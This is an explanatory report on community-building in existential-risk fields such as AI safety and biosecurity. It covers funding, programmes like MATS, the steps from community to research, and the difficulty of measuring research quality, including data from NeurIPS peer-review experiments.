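# Community-building in existential-risk fields: how it is meant to improve research, and how to test whether it does

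## What is community-building in existential-risk fields?

Community-building in existential-risk fields means recruiting, training, connecting or supporting people who study and try to prevent disasters that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It includes university reading groups, online courses, research fellowships, conferences, shared offices and internet forums. Philanthropic funders, who pay for much of it, also call it field-building or capacity-building. They expect a better community to produce better research, which would in turn lower the risk.

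The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the loss must be permanent, he classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover from it. Funders often prefer a broader term, global catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, defines this in *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* as a risk of severe or even irreversible harm to humans on a global scale. A pandemic that collapsed the world economy would meet that definition but might not meet Bostrom's. Coefficient Giving concentrates on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered diseases, whichever term is used.

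Direct work is research, policy or engineering aimed at the risk itself. Designing a test for dangerous behaviour in an AI system is direct work, while running a course on designing such tests is community-building. The two can overlap. In *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, Coefficient Giving describes a programme that is unlikely to fund an academic lab's general research but may fund a mentorship scheme the lab hosts. The funder expects many grants to include both direct work and community-building.

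A theory of change lists the steps that are meant to lead from an activity to its goal, and the assumption behind each step. The organiser of a reading group might write that students read about AI risk, some of them seek research training, some of those find jobs, and their research makes AI safer. Any step can fail, for example because the reading changes nobody's plans or because there are no jobs.

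### The main activities

University groups are often a person's first contact with the field. At Harvard, before any formal AI safety group existed, seven to ten people met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. The Harvard AI Safety Team later ran reading groups and retreats. These details come from career histories collected by Asya, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, for a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and it has supplied many of the people and much of the money in these fields.)

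Courses give newcomers a shared body of knowledge. BlueDot Impact, for example, teaches technical AI safety and AI governance online. In a mentored research fellowship, participants do a piece of research under someone experienced. The best known is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) in Berkeley, California. Career advice comes from organisations such as 80,000 Hours, which also keeps a job board for people who want to work on these problems.

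Other activities mostly serve people who are already in the field, or nearly so. FAR.AI, a research organisation, held a workshop in New Orleans in 2023 on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Constellation is a shared office in Berkeley for several research organisations and independent researchers, and it also runs fellowships and workshops there. Many alignment researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. According to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in Transformer (a news outlet whose main funder is Coefficient Giving), these forums offer detailed and quick discussion that is rare in academic venues. Admission to the Alignment Forum depends on the trust of existing members, and a professional job in alignment is not enough.

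One person may pass through several of these in turn. Adam, one of the people Asya asked, joined a reading group run by the Harvard team and made most of his close friends there. At one of the group's retreats he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a technical AI safety lab. He then applied to MATS and spent his fellowship at Redwood. He took time off university and has worked at Redwood since. Asya chose people whose work Asya thought valuable, so their histories show successful paths but can't be used to estimate how many students went to the same reading groups and then did something else.

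### A short history

Scientists worried about nuclear weapons built the earliest of these communities. Former members of the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, gathered around the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the journal that created the Doomsday Clock. In 1955 the Russell–Einstein Manifesto warned that nuclear war could end the human species, and the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs grew out of it two years later. Pugwash brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Most were already eminent, and the conferences were meant more to get them talking to one another than to train successors.

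Existential risk later became a subject of its own, studied at small institutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, where it shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism until it closed in 2024. Cambridge established its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Yudkowsky's writing, much of it online, drew in readers who became researchers. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics treated the subject as "very fringe". People who wanted to work on it had little choice but to find colleagues outside the usual departments.

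Biosecurity had a more conventional base in public health and government, and its community-building was more conventional too. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has run a fellowship for early-career specialists for over a decade. The newer Frontier Biodefense Fellowship has a narrower purpose. It trains people for "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection in case prevention fails, which its founders consider severely neglected. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* argues that the worst biological risks come mostly from engineered pathogens, that AI may be increasing these risks, and that prevention at the source will not be enough.

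In AI safety, Open Philanthropy began making grants in 2015. The field was so small that the money went mainly to early research centres and to what the funder calls talent pipelines, meaning programmes that turn interested people into qualified ones. MATS shows how far one of these could grow. By the account in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it began as a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The funder gave $250,000 in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and admits between 4 and 7 percent of applicants. (The letter's author discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025.)

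Programmes multiplied from about 2021. Online AI safety courses appeared, Redwood held machine learning bootcamps, and a series of invitation-only workshops took place in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2022. Participants quickly became organisers. Ryan, who has co-led MATS since late 2022, had taken the first online course and then the MATS pilot, and he got the job after sending an organiser a document on how to improve the programme. By a rough count, AI safety employed about 400 people full-time in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, in technical and non-technical work combined.

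### How much money

When Asya wrote, Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team had 11 staff, a third of the organisation's grantmaking capacity for AI. The team gave away over $150 million in 2025. That year, the technical AI safety team gave $157 million, according to Coefficient Giving, and the AI governance and policy team gave over $140 million, according to the organisation's hiring notice *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. About a third of the three teams' funding therefore went to community-building. This is approximate because the capacity-building team also funds some work outside AI, and the governance team funds some field-building.

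Most individual grants are much smaller than these totals suggest. In 2025 Open Philanthropy listed a capacity-building grant of $1,647,005 to the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office and research centre. Longterm Wiki (2026), a weaker source because it is a third-party copy of the funder's records, lists an October 2024 grant of $886,285 to Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups.

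The available funding totals for 2026 don't list community-building separately. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports combined commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. August 2026 alone accounted for $352 million. Biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million in 2026 when the funder published the figures.

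Community-building may not have kept its share of the larger sum. The biggest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which is direct work. That is about as much as the capacity-building team gave in all of 2025. The team's budget has very probably grown too, but we can't tell from these totals by how much.

### More people, or better relations among them

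"A better community" can mean one that has grown in size, with more people, or more capable people, working on the problem. It can also mean one with higher community quality, which is how well members are connected, criticise one another, share knowledge and support one another. A course that brings ten newcomers into a field adds to its size even if they never meet anyone already there. A weekly seminar where existing researchers criticise one another's drafts may improve quality without adding anybody.

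Connections have practical uses, such as making hiring easier. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been hiring for a new team, told Transformer that an applicant he already knew was far easier to deal with than a stranger, whom he would first have to vet. This benefit depends on people knowing each other, so a larger field does not automatically provide it. Fast growth could even reduce it, since each member would know a smaller fraction of the others.

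Funders' definitions cover both bringing people into a field and connecting those already in it. Coefficient Giving describes capacity-building as increasing the number of careers devoted to these problems, supporting the people already working on them, and sharing knowledge. But Asya describes the team's remit as, roughly, increasing the amount of talent aimed at preventing global catastrophes, which puts the emphasis on numbers. The largest grantees Asya names include MATS, BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours and many university groups, all of which mainly bring people in. The same list includes Constellation, the London Initiative for Safe AI and FAR.AI's events, which do more to connect people already in the field. Judging by those names, most of the money goes to growing the field, though the list doesn't show how much each grantee received.

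The evidence also tends to concern recruitment. Coefficient Giving surveyed people in or near the field in 2020 and 2023 and asked what had influenced their careers. The answers can help show whether programmes recruit people, but not whether researchers who know and criticise one another produce better work, which is a separate claim and harder to test. The argument that recruiting one able friend can be worth more than doing the work oneself is also about how many people do the work.

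Many programmes both recruit people and help them form friendships, which makes the programmes hard to study. Adam's reading group, for example, recruited him and gave him most of his friends. If his research turns out well, it will be hard to tell how much the recruitment or the friendships contributed, if at all.

### What would have happened anyway

Suppose members of a town's running club finish a ten-kilometre race in 50 minutes on average, while the town's other runners take 60. Keen runners tend to join running clubs, so many of the members would have been quick without it. A council deciding whether to subsidise the club needs to know how much faster the members run than they would have if they had never joined. That difference is the club's counterfactual effect. Nobody can observe it directly, because the same person can't both join and stay out. The part of the ten-minute gap that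 comes from who joined, rather than from what the club did for them, is a selection effect.

Now suppose that 200 people apply for 100 places and the club draws names out of a hat, which makes this a randomised trial. Because the draw is random, the winners and losers will be alike on average in fitness, keenness and anything nobody measured. If after a year the winners average 50 minutes and the losers 52, the best estimate is that the club took two minutes off its members' times, and that the other eight minutes of the gap reflect the sort of people who apply. Some of the losers will have trained alone or joined another club, but the trial is still useful to the council, which wants to know what this club adds to what people would do without it. A bigger problem is that with only 100 runners in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of a minute or two, so a careful council would want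 a larger trial or a second one.

If a fellowship rejects more than nine in ten applicants, its alumni would probably have done well somewhere without it, so their later success cannot by itself show what the fellowship did for them. A programme can also help people enter a field sooner when they would have entered it eventually. One person who commented on Asya's post before publication had received a career grant and a governance fellowship. This person thought they would probably have ended up in AI governance without the programmes, but that the two had got them there much faster. The effect in that case was the years gained, whereas counting only the people who ended up in the field would have credited the programmes with a whole career.

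## By what steps is a better community supposed to produce better research?

A community-building activity is meant to change people or their relationships, which then changes research, which somebody uses to lower existential risk. For example, bringing someone into a field two years early adds two years of research, but whether that lowers the risk depends on what the person does with those years and whether anybody acts on the results.

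Suppose that at a biosecurity retreat, an engineer who designs air filters meets an epidemiologist who models outbreaks. Together they find that putting filters in a few kinds of places, such as hospital waiting rooms, would slow an epidemic far more than spreading the same filters evenly over a city. A health ministry reads their paper and buys the filters. Years later someone releases an engineered virus, and the filters slow its spread enough for a vaccine to arrive in time.

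Each step in this story rests on an assumption. The organiser of the retreat assumes that the two would not have met otherwise and that meeting is enough to get them working together, but they might never speak again. If they do start a project, it has to be better than what each would have done alone. It could easily be worse, since joint projects need meetings and compromises, and the engineer may have dropped a promising filter design to make time. Someone with the power to act on the paper then has to read it, and even if the paper is good, the ministry may have no money for filters. The filters also have to work against the disaster that actually comes, and they would do little against a virus that spreads mainly by touch.

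If each of these four links has a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain has about a 24 percent chance. A funder might accept those odds for a cheap retreat. But even a study that proved retreats start collaborations would raise the figure only to about 34 percent, because the other three links would be as uncertain as before.

The EA Forum's *Theory of change* divides a chain like this into activities, outputs, intermediate outcomes and impact. For a charity that distributes bednets, the output is that people have nets, the intermediate outcomes are that they use them and fewer catch malaria, and the impact is the lives saved. The page advises planners to work backwards from the impact and to state how confident they are in each step and who carries it out. In the filter example the organiser acts only at the start, so running a better retreat can't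 fix a ministry's budget. The page also warns against stopping short of the real goal, for instance at the number of immunisations when the goal is health. A fellowship makes the same mistake if it stops at counting its fellows, or even their papers.

### Researchers, output and the choice of question

The link from people to research is the one that funders' claims about community mostly concern, and some arithmetic helps to separate its parts:

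useful research = researchers × output per researcher × share of output on questions that matter

Output here must account for quality, so that one excellent paper can count for more than several poor ones. Suppose a field has 100 researchers who each write two good papers a year, and half of those papers address questions that matter for the risk. The field then produces 100 useful papers a year. If each factor rises by 5 percent, 105 researchers write 2.1 good papers each, 52.5 percent of the papers are relevant, and the field produces about 116 useful papers a year. The gain is nearly 16 percent because the factors multiply (1.05 × 1.05 × 1.05 ≈ 1.158).

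Now suppose the number of researchers and their output rise as before, but the field shifts towards questions that are easier to publish on. The 105 researchers write about 220 papers. If the relevant share falls from 50 percent to a little over 45, the field is back at 100 useful papers, even though it has more researchers and more papers than before.

These percentages refer to the whole field. If a course reaches a tenth of the researchers and makes them 5 percent more productive, it raises the field's average output by only 0.5 percent.

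The equation is true by definition, so it can't show how the factors affect one another. If the five newcomers in the example write one paper a year and everyone else writes two, the field's headcount grows by 5 percent but its output grows by only 2.5 percent. A comment on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* makes a related objection to the post, which divides its estimate of the alignment community's chance of averting disaster by the number of people in the field. The commenter argues that 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would, so an additional person should expect to contribute less than the average.

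The share of work on questions that matter is probably the hardest factor to estimate. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* made a similar estimate for universities by multiplying the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, 84,000 to 103,000, by the share of their work that bears on long-term safety. That share included research on short-term safety that also helps in the long term, and research on making AI more capable that happens to help with long-term safety too. The author concedes that none of the numbers behind the share is obvious. With 90,000 researchers, a share of 1 percent would equal 900 people working on long-term safety, and a share of 3 percent would equal 2,700. The difference is larger than the roughly 1,100 people whom AI safety employed full-time in 2025. A disagreement of two percentage points about which work is relevant can therefore change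 the estimate by more than all the field's courses and fellowships do.

### Six routes from community to research

Community-building could change research in at least six ways, and a programme may use several at once. They affect different parts of research, so a study designed to detect one effect can miss another.

| Route | What it should change most | What one would see if it worked |
|---|---|---|
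| Recruitment | Quantity, through more researchers | The field has more able researchers than it would have had, and not just different people in the same posts |
| Training and mentorship | Quality | Former trainees do better work than equally able people without the training, and still do so after the mentor has gone |
| Matching of collaborators | Quality | People who would not otherwise have worked together produce better work jointly than separately |
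| Faster exchange of results and criticism | Quantity and quality | Fewer teams repeat one another's work, and critics find errors before others build on them |
| Norms of reasoning and candour | Choice of question | Researchers drop weak projects sooner and publish their failures |
| Retention | Quantity, through longer careers | Fewer good researchers leave, and those who stay go on producing |

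The usual argument for recruitment is the multiplier effect. Asya Bergal, the Coefficient Giving grantmaker who collected the career histories, sets it out in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Someone who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend into direct work for life almost doubles their own lifetime impact. Bergal notes that this depends on how good one's own direct work would have been and how easily one can persuade people of equal ability. It also depends on there being a job for the friend, because the field gains nothing if someone just as good would have filled the post. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field gives too little status to people who start organisations, and that this slows the growth of research groups. If so, recruiting one founder could create posts for several other recruits. The author is a founder, declares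 the conflict of interest, and admits to having less evidence than they would like.

Recruiting someone also takes them away from other work. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Bergal's essay asked why somebody with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should move to AI safety, and reported meeting dozens of people who seemed under pressure to work on AI whatever their skills or interests. A reply cited two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. We can't tell from these two successes what public health lost, or how things went for the dozens of people the commenter had met.

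Training should make people better at research, but it can change a career without doing so. Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal about a year of three AI safety internships. He learned real skills at DeepMind, but he described his research at the Future of Humanity Institute as "kind of useless impact wise". Another internship suffered because it was remote, with an eight-hour time difference. He still valued the year because it convinced him he could have a career in the field. He then joined Anthropic, an AI company, where Chris Olah mentored him and he discovered a talent for mechanistic interpretability (working out what computations happen inside a neural network). All three internships would count as successes in a study of careers, but perhaps only one would in a study of research skill. Training can also fail even when it produces a very good paper, if the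 mentor has all the ideas and the trainee only carries them out. The trainee's next paper, written without the mentor, may be much worse.

The filter example illustrates matching, and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for signs that they deceive their users or developers, is a real case. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had time during MATS to develop a research agenda, and he met some of Apollo's first staff there. He says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist" without the programme. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, went to a small workshop in 2022 and talked to Tao Lin, who offered him a teaching job at Redwood's machine learning bootcamp. Nadeau expected to be in the Bay Area for three days but stayed six weeks, and an internship followed. He calls his attendance at the workshop "extremely random". We can't know from his story whether a different guest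 list would have given him an equally good start or none at all.

A match can also be between people who already know each other. 80,000 Hours introduced Nanda to some researchers he already knew but hadn't felt able to approach himself, and a count of new acquaintances would leave those introductions out. One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay, who runs online programmes, noticed that the personal encouragement in these stories often came from workshops and other in-person events, and wondered how to provide more of it online. Matching assumes that the partners bring different things to the work. If an organiser introduces people with the same training and opinions, they may enjoy collaborating but add little to what either would have done alone.

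Faster exchange matters most when a field moves quickly. According to Transformer, peer-reviewed publications can't keep up with AI, and even senior machine learning researchers have mostly abandoned journals for preprint servers, where they can post papers without waiting for reviewers. Writing a paper still takes time, which deters safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon. A forum post may take only an afternoon, and a colleague in a shared office can hear about a failed experiment the same day. If that colleague was about to run the same experiment, the field saves some weeks of work. Relying on faster exchange assumes that quick criticism is good enough. Twenty comments in a day may all concern the introduction while nobody checks the data, which may leave the author more confident than the work deserves.

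Norms of reasoning and candour can affect which questions people work on. In a group where a junior researcher can tell a senior one that a project is hopeless, the senior one may switch to something better a year sooner. Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI for 80,000 Hours, left a 2022 workshop persuaded that AI safety was important but less convinced that theoretical alignment work was the way to do it. One would hope for this kind of change from honest discussion, though his account doesn't show whether his new view was correct. But if members freely criticise the details of one another's work and leave their shared assumptions alone, the norms produce conformity.

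A community keeps people in the field through money, friendship and morale. Before he received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, Hobbhahn worried about whether AI safety work was financially responsible and what it would do to his career. The grant made those worries seem smaller, and it encouraged him that somebody thought he was worth betting on. Companionship mattered more to Adam, the Redwood researcher who made most of his friends in the Harvard reading group. He imagines that without the club he would have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, remembers students in the same group reminding him to apply for things and making sure he didn't get lost along the way.

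One commenter on the LessWrong copy proposed insurance for people who leave a job to start a community-building project. If the project failed and they couldn't find decent work, a funder would pay them 2,000 to 5,000 a month for up to five years. The commenter expected the fund to pay out rarely, because most of these people could find another job within months, even though they fear they couldn't. Such support helps research if the people who stay are good at it. But friends and a steady grant can also keep someone for years in a field where they produce little, when they would have been happier and more useful elsewhere.

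### What organisations have published

In 2023, the organisers of the ERA Fellowship, an eight-week paid research programme in Cambridge, set out their theory of change and rated their confidence in each assumption. They expected fellows to improve their research skills, find out whether the work suited them and meet possible collaborators. In the long run, they expected more fellows to work on existential risk and to produce better research. They were highly confident that networking leads to collaboration, partly because past fellows had named networking as the most valuable part of the programme. This is weak support, since people can enjoy meeting one another and never work together, but the organisers also cited outside research. They had low confidence that fellows would stay in the field. From personal contact and a rough online search, they guessed that about 80 percent of earlier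 fellows were still doing relevant work and about 60 percent were doing direct research.

The weakest step in ERA's reasoning is the one from better-trained people to better research. The organisers predicted higher quality but declined to discuss what "better" research means or how to monitor it. They also counted it as a success whether a fellow stayed in the field or left for something else valuable. They recognised the problem with this, and asked how they could tell real success from a habit of explaining every outcome as a good one. They listed no assumptions about who would use the research or why using it would lower the risk.

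CEEALAR, a residence for people working on catastrophic risks, starts from a different obstacle. It holds that people can't work on these risks because they lack resources and opportunities, and that effective altruism loses talent because it has no cheap, low-risk way to support people without savings, connections or a record of success. For this support to lead to better research, the people held back by money must also be capable of good work, and applicants with no record are the hardest to judge. ERA had more than 600 applicants in 2023, so it could be choosier. Evidence that CEEALAR's residents were short of money would confirm the obstacle, but not that housing them leads to better research. Testing that would require comparing what residents produce with what similar people produce while keeping an ordinary job.

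A forum such as LessWrong, which Lightcone Infrastructure runs, has to work differently, because most readers never enrol in anything. Someone posts a half-finished argument, readers point out mistakes, and later writers build on the parts that hold up. Over the years this could produce intellectual progress. The posts and replies are public, so anyone can check that the exchange took place. It is much harder to show that the ideas people build on are true and not merely popular, or that anyone outside the forum uses them. Bergal reports that 12 of 329 respondents to the funder's 2023 survey named LessWrong among the four main influences on their careers, but this is evidence only about recruitment.

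### How the last link could run backwards

More research in a field could also raise the risk that the field exists to reduce. In AI safety, the main worry is capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion asked to what extent community-building sends people into capabilities research, and another answered with invented numbers. If the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. But the extra capabilities researchers also bring very powerful AI closer. If the danger depends mostly on how soon it arrives, the better ratio may not make up for the lost time.

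A commenter from MATS guessed that one new safety researcher of ordinary ability probably makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, but allowed that the number might be ten. The same commenter reported that MATS alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by eight to one, so on either guess MATS does far more to help safety than to harm it. Another objection is that someone employed in safety could still be speeding up capabilities, because alignment work that makes today's systems more reliable may also help companies build stronger ones without helping anyone control them.

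Another commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, founded as a result of community-building around existential risk, and that if they count, community-building has probably done more harm than good so far. Bergal replied that anyone who counts the companies must also count the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risks. Without that movement, Bergal thinks, the world would face these risks more blindly and have less time to prepare. Bergal's reasons were close to those of Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone. The two sides mainly disagree about what would have happened without community-building. Comparing individual programmes can't answer that question, because it only shows where each programme's participants go.

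### Does the impact come through research at all?

A shorter exchange in the same discussion concerns the middle of the chain, where newcomers become useful researchers. One commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, and guessed that about half of the people entering AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. The commenter concluded that community-builders should give less priority to recruiting beginners. Bergal, answering a separate question about timelines, said that people often start doing useful work within a year of getting engaged, including some university students. Bergal thought only work with much younger people, such as high school students, would lose much of its value if powerful AI is close.

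A second commenter rejected the original comment's premise, replying that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes through their research, so it matters little whether AI overtakes them at it. When asked, the commenter said that most of the impact comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI, what is at stake and what might reduce the risk, and that another large part could come from building tools, or using AI systems, to help governments or companies coordinate. The commenter also thinks most current alignment research is useless, but says this isn't the main reason for the view, since most work in any field is useless.

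The response was that research ability matters even if research output doesn't, because experienced people gain nothing from working with a newcomer who can't contribute, so the newcomer will struggle to find mentors and get fewer chances to advance. The second commenter wasn't persuaded, and asked whether this meant newcomers would miss invitations to talk to policymakers or fail as writers. If it meant fewer of them would get jobs at AI companies, the commenter considered that an advantage. The other side had already accepted that the argument was much weaker for policy and communications work.

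Neither side offered data, but the career histories in Bergal's essay are relevant. Of the nine people in them, five now work outside research: two make grants, one runs MATS, one presents videos, and one founded a conference and works on other community-building projects. These hand-picked cases can't show how impact is distributed across the field, but a study that counted each person's papers would record little or nothing for these five. Some of them still affect research through other people. The director of MATS may influence research more than most researchers do, and Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood, told Bergal that MATS had helped to produce "a huge amount" of AI safety research that he was glad to have. A count of research across the whole field would include such indirect contributions, but not effects outside research, such as a video changing a minister's mind.

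If the second commenter is right, research output is the wrong outcome to test. Suppose participants in one workshop go on to write four sound papers that nobody uses. Another workshop leads to no papers, but one of its participants later persuades a government to make AI companies report dangerous incidents. Counting papers would favour the first workshop, although the second may have done more to lower the risk. A fair comparison would also have to track what officials, companies and the public came to understand, and what they then decided.

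## How can community quality and research quality be measured?

Testing whether a better community produces better research requires measuring the quality of both. Most measures in use are proxies, which can mislead because they leave something out or because people start trying to score well on them.

### Measures of a community

Co-authorship is the easiest record of who works with whom. Evaluators can map it as a network, with a link between any two people who have written a paper together, and check whether a programme's participants gain links afterwards. But co-authorship doesn't capture most of what colleagues do for each other, such as talking a friend out of a hopeless project. Joint papers also appear long after the conversations that started them, and authors sometimes add a name as a favour.

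An advice network is closer to what a funder wants to know. Each member answers a question such as "Who commented on your work in the past three months?" People forget, and they may prefer to name someone famous, so it helps to ask the adviser too and count only links that both report. Two friends could still agree to name each other if money depended on the number of links.

Researchers' responses to criticism are partly public. *Position* (2025), which calls for a conference track devoted to refutations, describes a prize-winning 2022 paper on training private machine learning models. Critics argued that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative, and they objected to an assumption in the proof. One could collect such cases and record how often the authors corrected the work, answered with new evidence or ignored the critics. This would miss criticism made in private and criticism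 that people were afraid to make. A rise in corrections could mean more honesty or more mistakes, and authors who want to look open-minded can concede small errors while defending a large one.

Willingness to dissent is harder to observe, but researchers can ask members the same survey question twice, once with names attached and once anonymously. If 40 percent express doubt about the field's most popular research agenda anonymously and only 15 percent do so under their own names, the 25-point gap is a rough measure of how risky they think dissent is. In a field of about a thousand people, some will not believe that the survey is anonymous. The gap is also zero in a group where everyone agrees, even if members would be afraid to dissent. And if leaders praise dissent, members can earn that praise by disagreeing on points that don't matter.

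Turnover is easy to count but hard to interpret. A researcher may leave because of exhaustion, because a ministry offered a more useful job, or because the work was making no progress and leaving was sensible. Low turnover may only mean that the grants are generous. An organisation can also lower its reported turnover by letting people who have left keep a title.

Surveys of trust and satisfaction mostly reach people who stayed. Those people may need the organiser's help with their next job, which gives them a reason to answer generously. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that participants rated the previous programme 9.4 out of 10 on average, with a median of 10. At least half therefore gave the highest possible mark, so even a much better programme could hardly have scored higher. A more specific question, such as whether participants could tell a senior colleague that the colleague's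 project will fail, would probably get fewer top marks, so its scores could still rise if the programme improved.

### Measures of research

Counting papers rewards people for dividing their work. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) describes authors who disguised duplicate submissions to AAAI, a large AI conference that has since explicitly forbidden the practice. The paper also discusses "thin slicing", where authors submit two or more very similar papers and hope that one is accepted. Paper counts also miss work that appears only on forums.

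Citations show that other authors found a paper worth mentioning, sometimes because it was wrong. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, used citations to follow up papers submitted in 2014 to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference they chaired that year. They concede that citations don't capture adoption in industry or public policy. If a community-building programme brings many new authors into a small field, everyone's citations may also go up without any paper having improved, and friends who met on the programme may cite each other more.

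Acceptance at a selective conference means that a few experts approved of the paper, but they may not have checked whether its result holds. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, describes a labmate who spent three months trying to improve on a method for generating text from language models. The paper introducing that method had been the 18th highest-scoring submission at ICLR, a leading conference, in 2025. The labmate found that he could make almost any of the text-generation methods look like the best by not controlling for how carefully each had been tuned. Acceptance can also depend on things unrelated to the paper. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of submissions, because 398 people connected with them had broken rules on using language models when reviewing other papers.

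Adoption by an AI company or a government is a measure closer to the goal of reducing risk. But companies keep some of the methods they use secret, and they are more likely to adopt a method that is cheap or profitable than one that only makes a disaster less likely. A researcher employed by a company can also get a method adopted there more easily than an outsider with a better one. Ministries sometimes cite a report in a strategy and then don't act on it.

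People can agree on how many new organisations a community has produced and still disagree about whether those organisations help. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by MATS co-leader Ryan Kidd, argued that urging young people to found AI safety organisations would by default produce businesses that sell AI companies simulated tasks for training their models. The commenter guessed that such businesses make things worse. Kidd replied that he knew of only two from the community, compared with about 150 organisations that promote AI safety. The commenter expected many more within a year or two, because the business had only recently become very profitable. A new organisation may also take staff from an older one that was doing good work.

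### How far expert judges agree

Asking experts to judge the work avoids some of these problems, provided that their judgements are reliable. NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second experiment and compares it with the first.

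| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, if committees had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

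The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but a second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. In 2021, the committees agreed least on which papers to single out for talks and special mention. One chose 29 and the other 25, with only 3 in common. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. Many of the other disagreements were close calls. Disagreement falls to 16 percent if we count a decision that a committee marked as borderline as compatible with either outcome.

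The 23 percent figure slightly understates how often the committees disagreed, because the 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and each counts as an agreement. Without them, the committees split on 203 of 764 papers, or about 27 percent. The experiment may also have changed how authors behaved, since they knew their paper had two chances. NeurIPS reported that committees accepted an average of 22.7 percent of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8 percent of the rest, and that this difference may have skewed the result somewhat.

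Cortes and Lawrence looked for the source of the disagreement in about 6,000 scores from 2014. They treated each score as a sum:

score = quality that all reviewers recognise + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

After removing leniency, they found that about half of the remaining variation in papers' scores was personal to the reviewer. Authors are no more consistent about their own work. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, the co-authors disagreed about a third of the time.

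Reviewers don't seem to recognise the most influential work reliably. For 414 accepted papers, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and citations seven years later (0.05, where 1 would be perfect and 0 none). Among the rejected papers they could trace to other outlets, higher scores did go with more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Part of this contrast may arise because the accepted papers had all scored fairly well, and scores that hardly vary can't predict much.

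Reviewers in other fields also judge research quality inconsistently. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts an experiment from around 1980 in which journals received papers they had already published. Only 3 of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine papers went through review again, and reviewers rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) draws on reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several disciplines. When one reviewer preferred one of two papers, a different reviewer agreed 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

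Nobody seems to have repeated the two-committee experiment since 2021. *The Review Lottery* (2026) instead estimates the noise at ICLR from public reviews for 2017 to 2025, and its simulation with three reviewers per committee reproduces the NeurIPS figure for 2021. A repeat today would be harder to interpret, because two reviewers who consult the same language model can agree without having judged the paper independently. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) examines how reviewers' criticisms have become more similar since language models came into use.

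A study of community-building can tolerate some disagreement between judges because it would compare groups, and random errors shrink in an average. If two committees' scores correlate at 0.55, comparing two groups takes about 1.8 times as many papers (1 ÷ 0.55) as it would with perfectly consistent judges, which is demanding but possible. Averaging does not reduce errors the judges share, though. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong.

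### Four obstacles in existential-risk research

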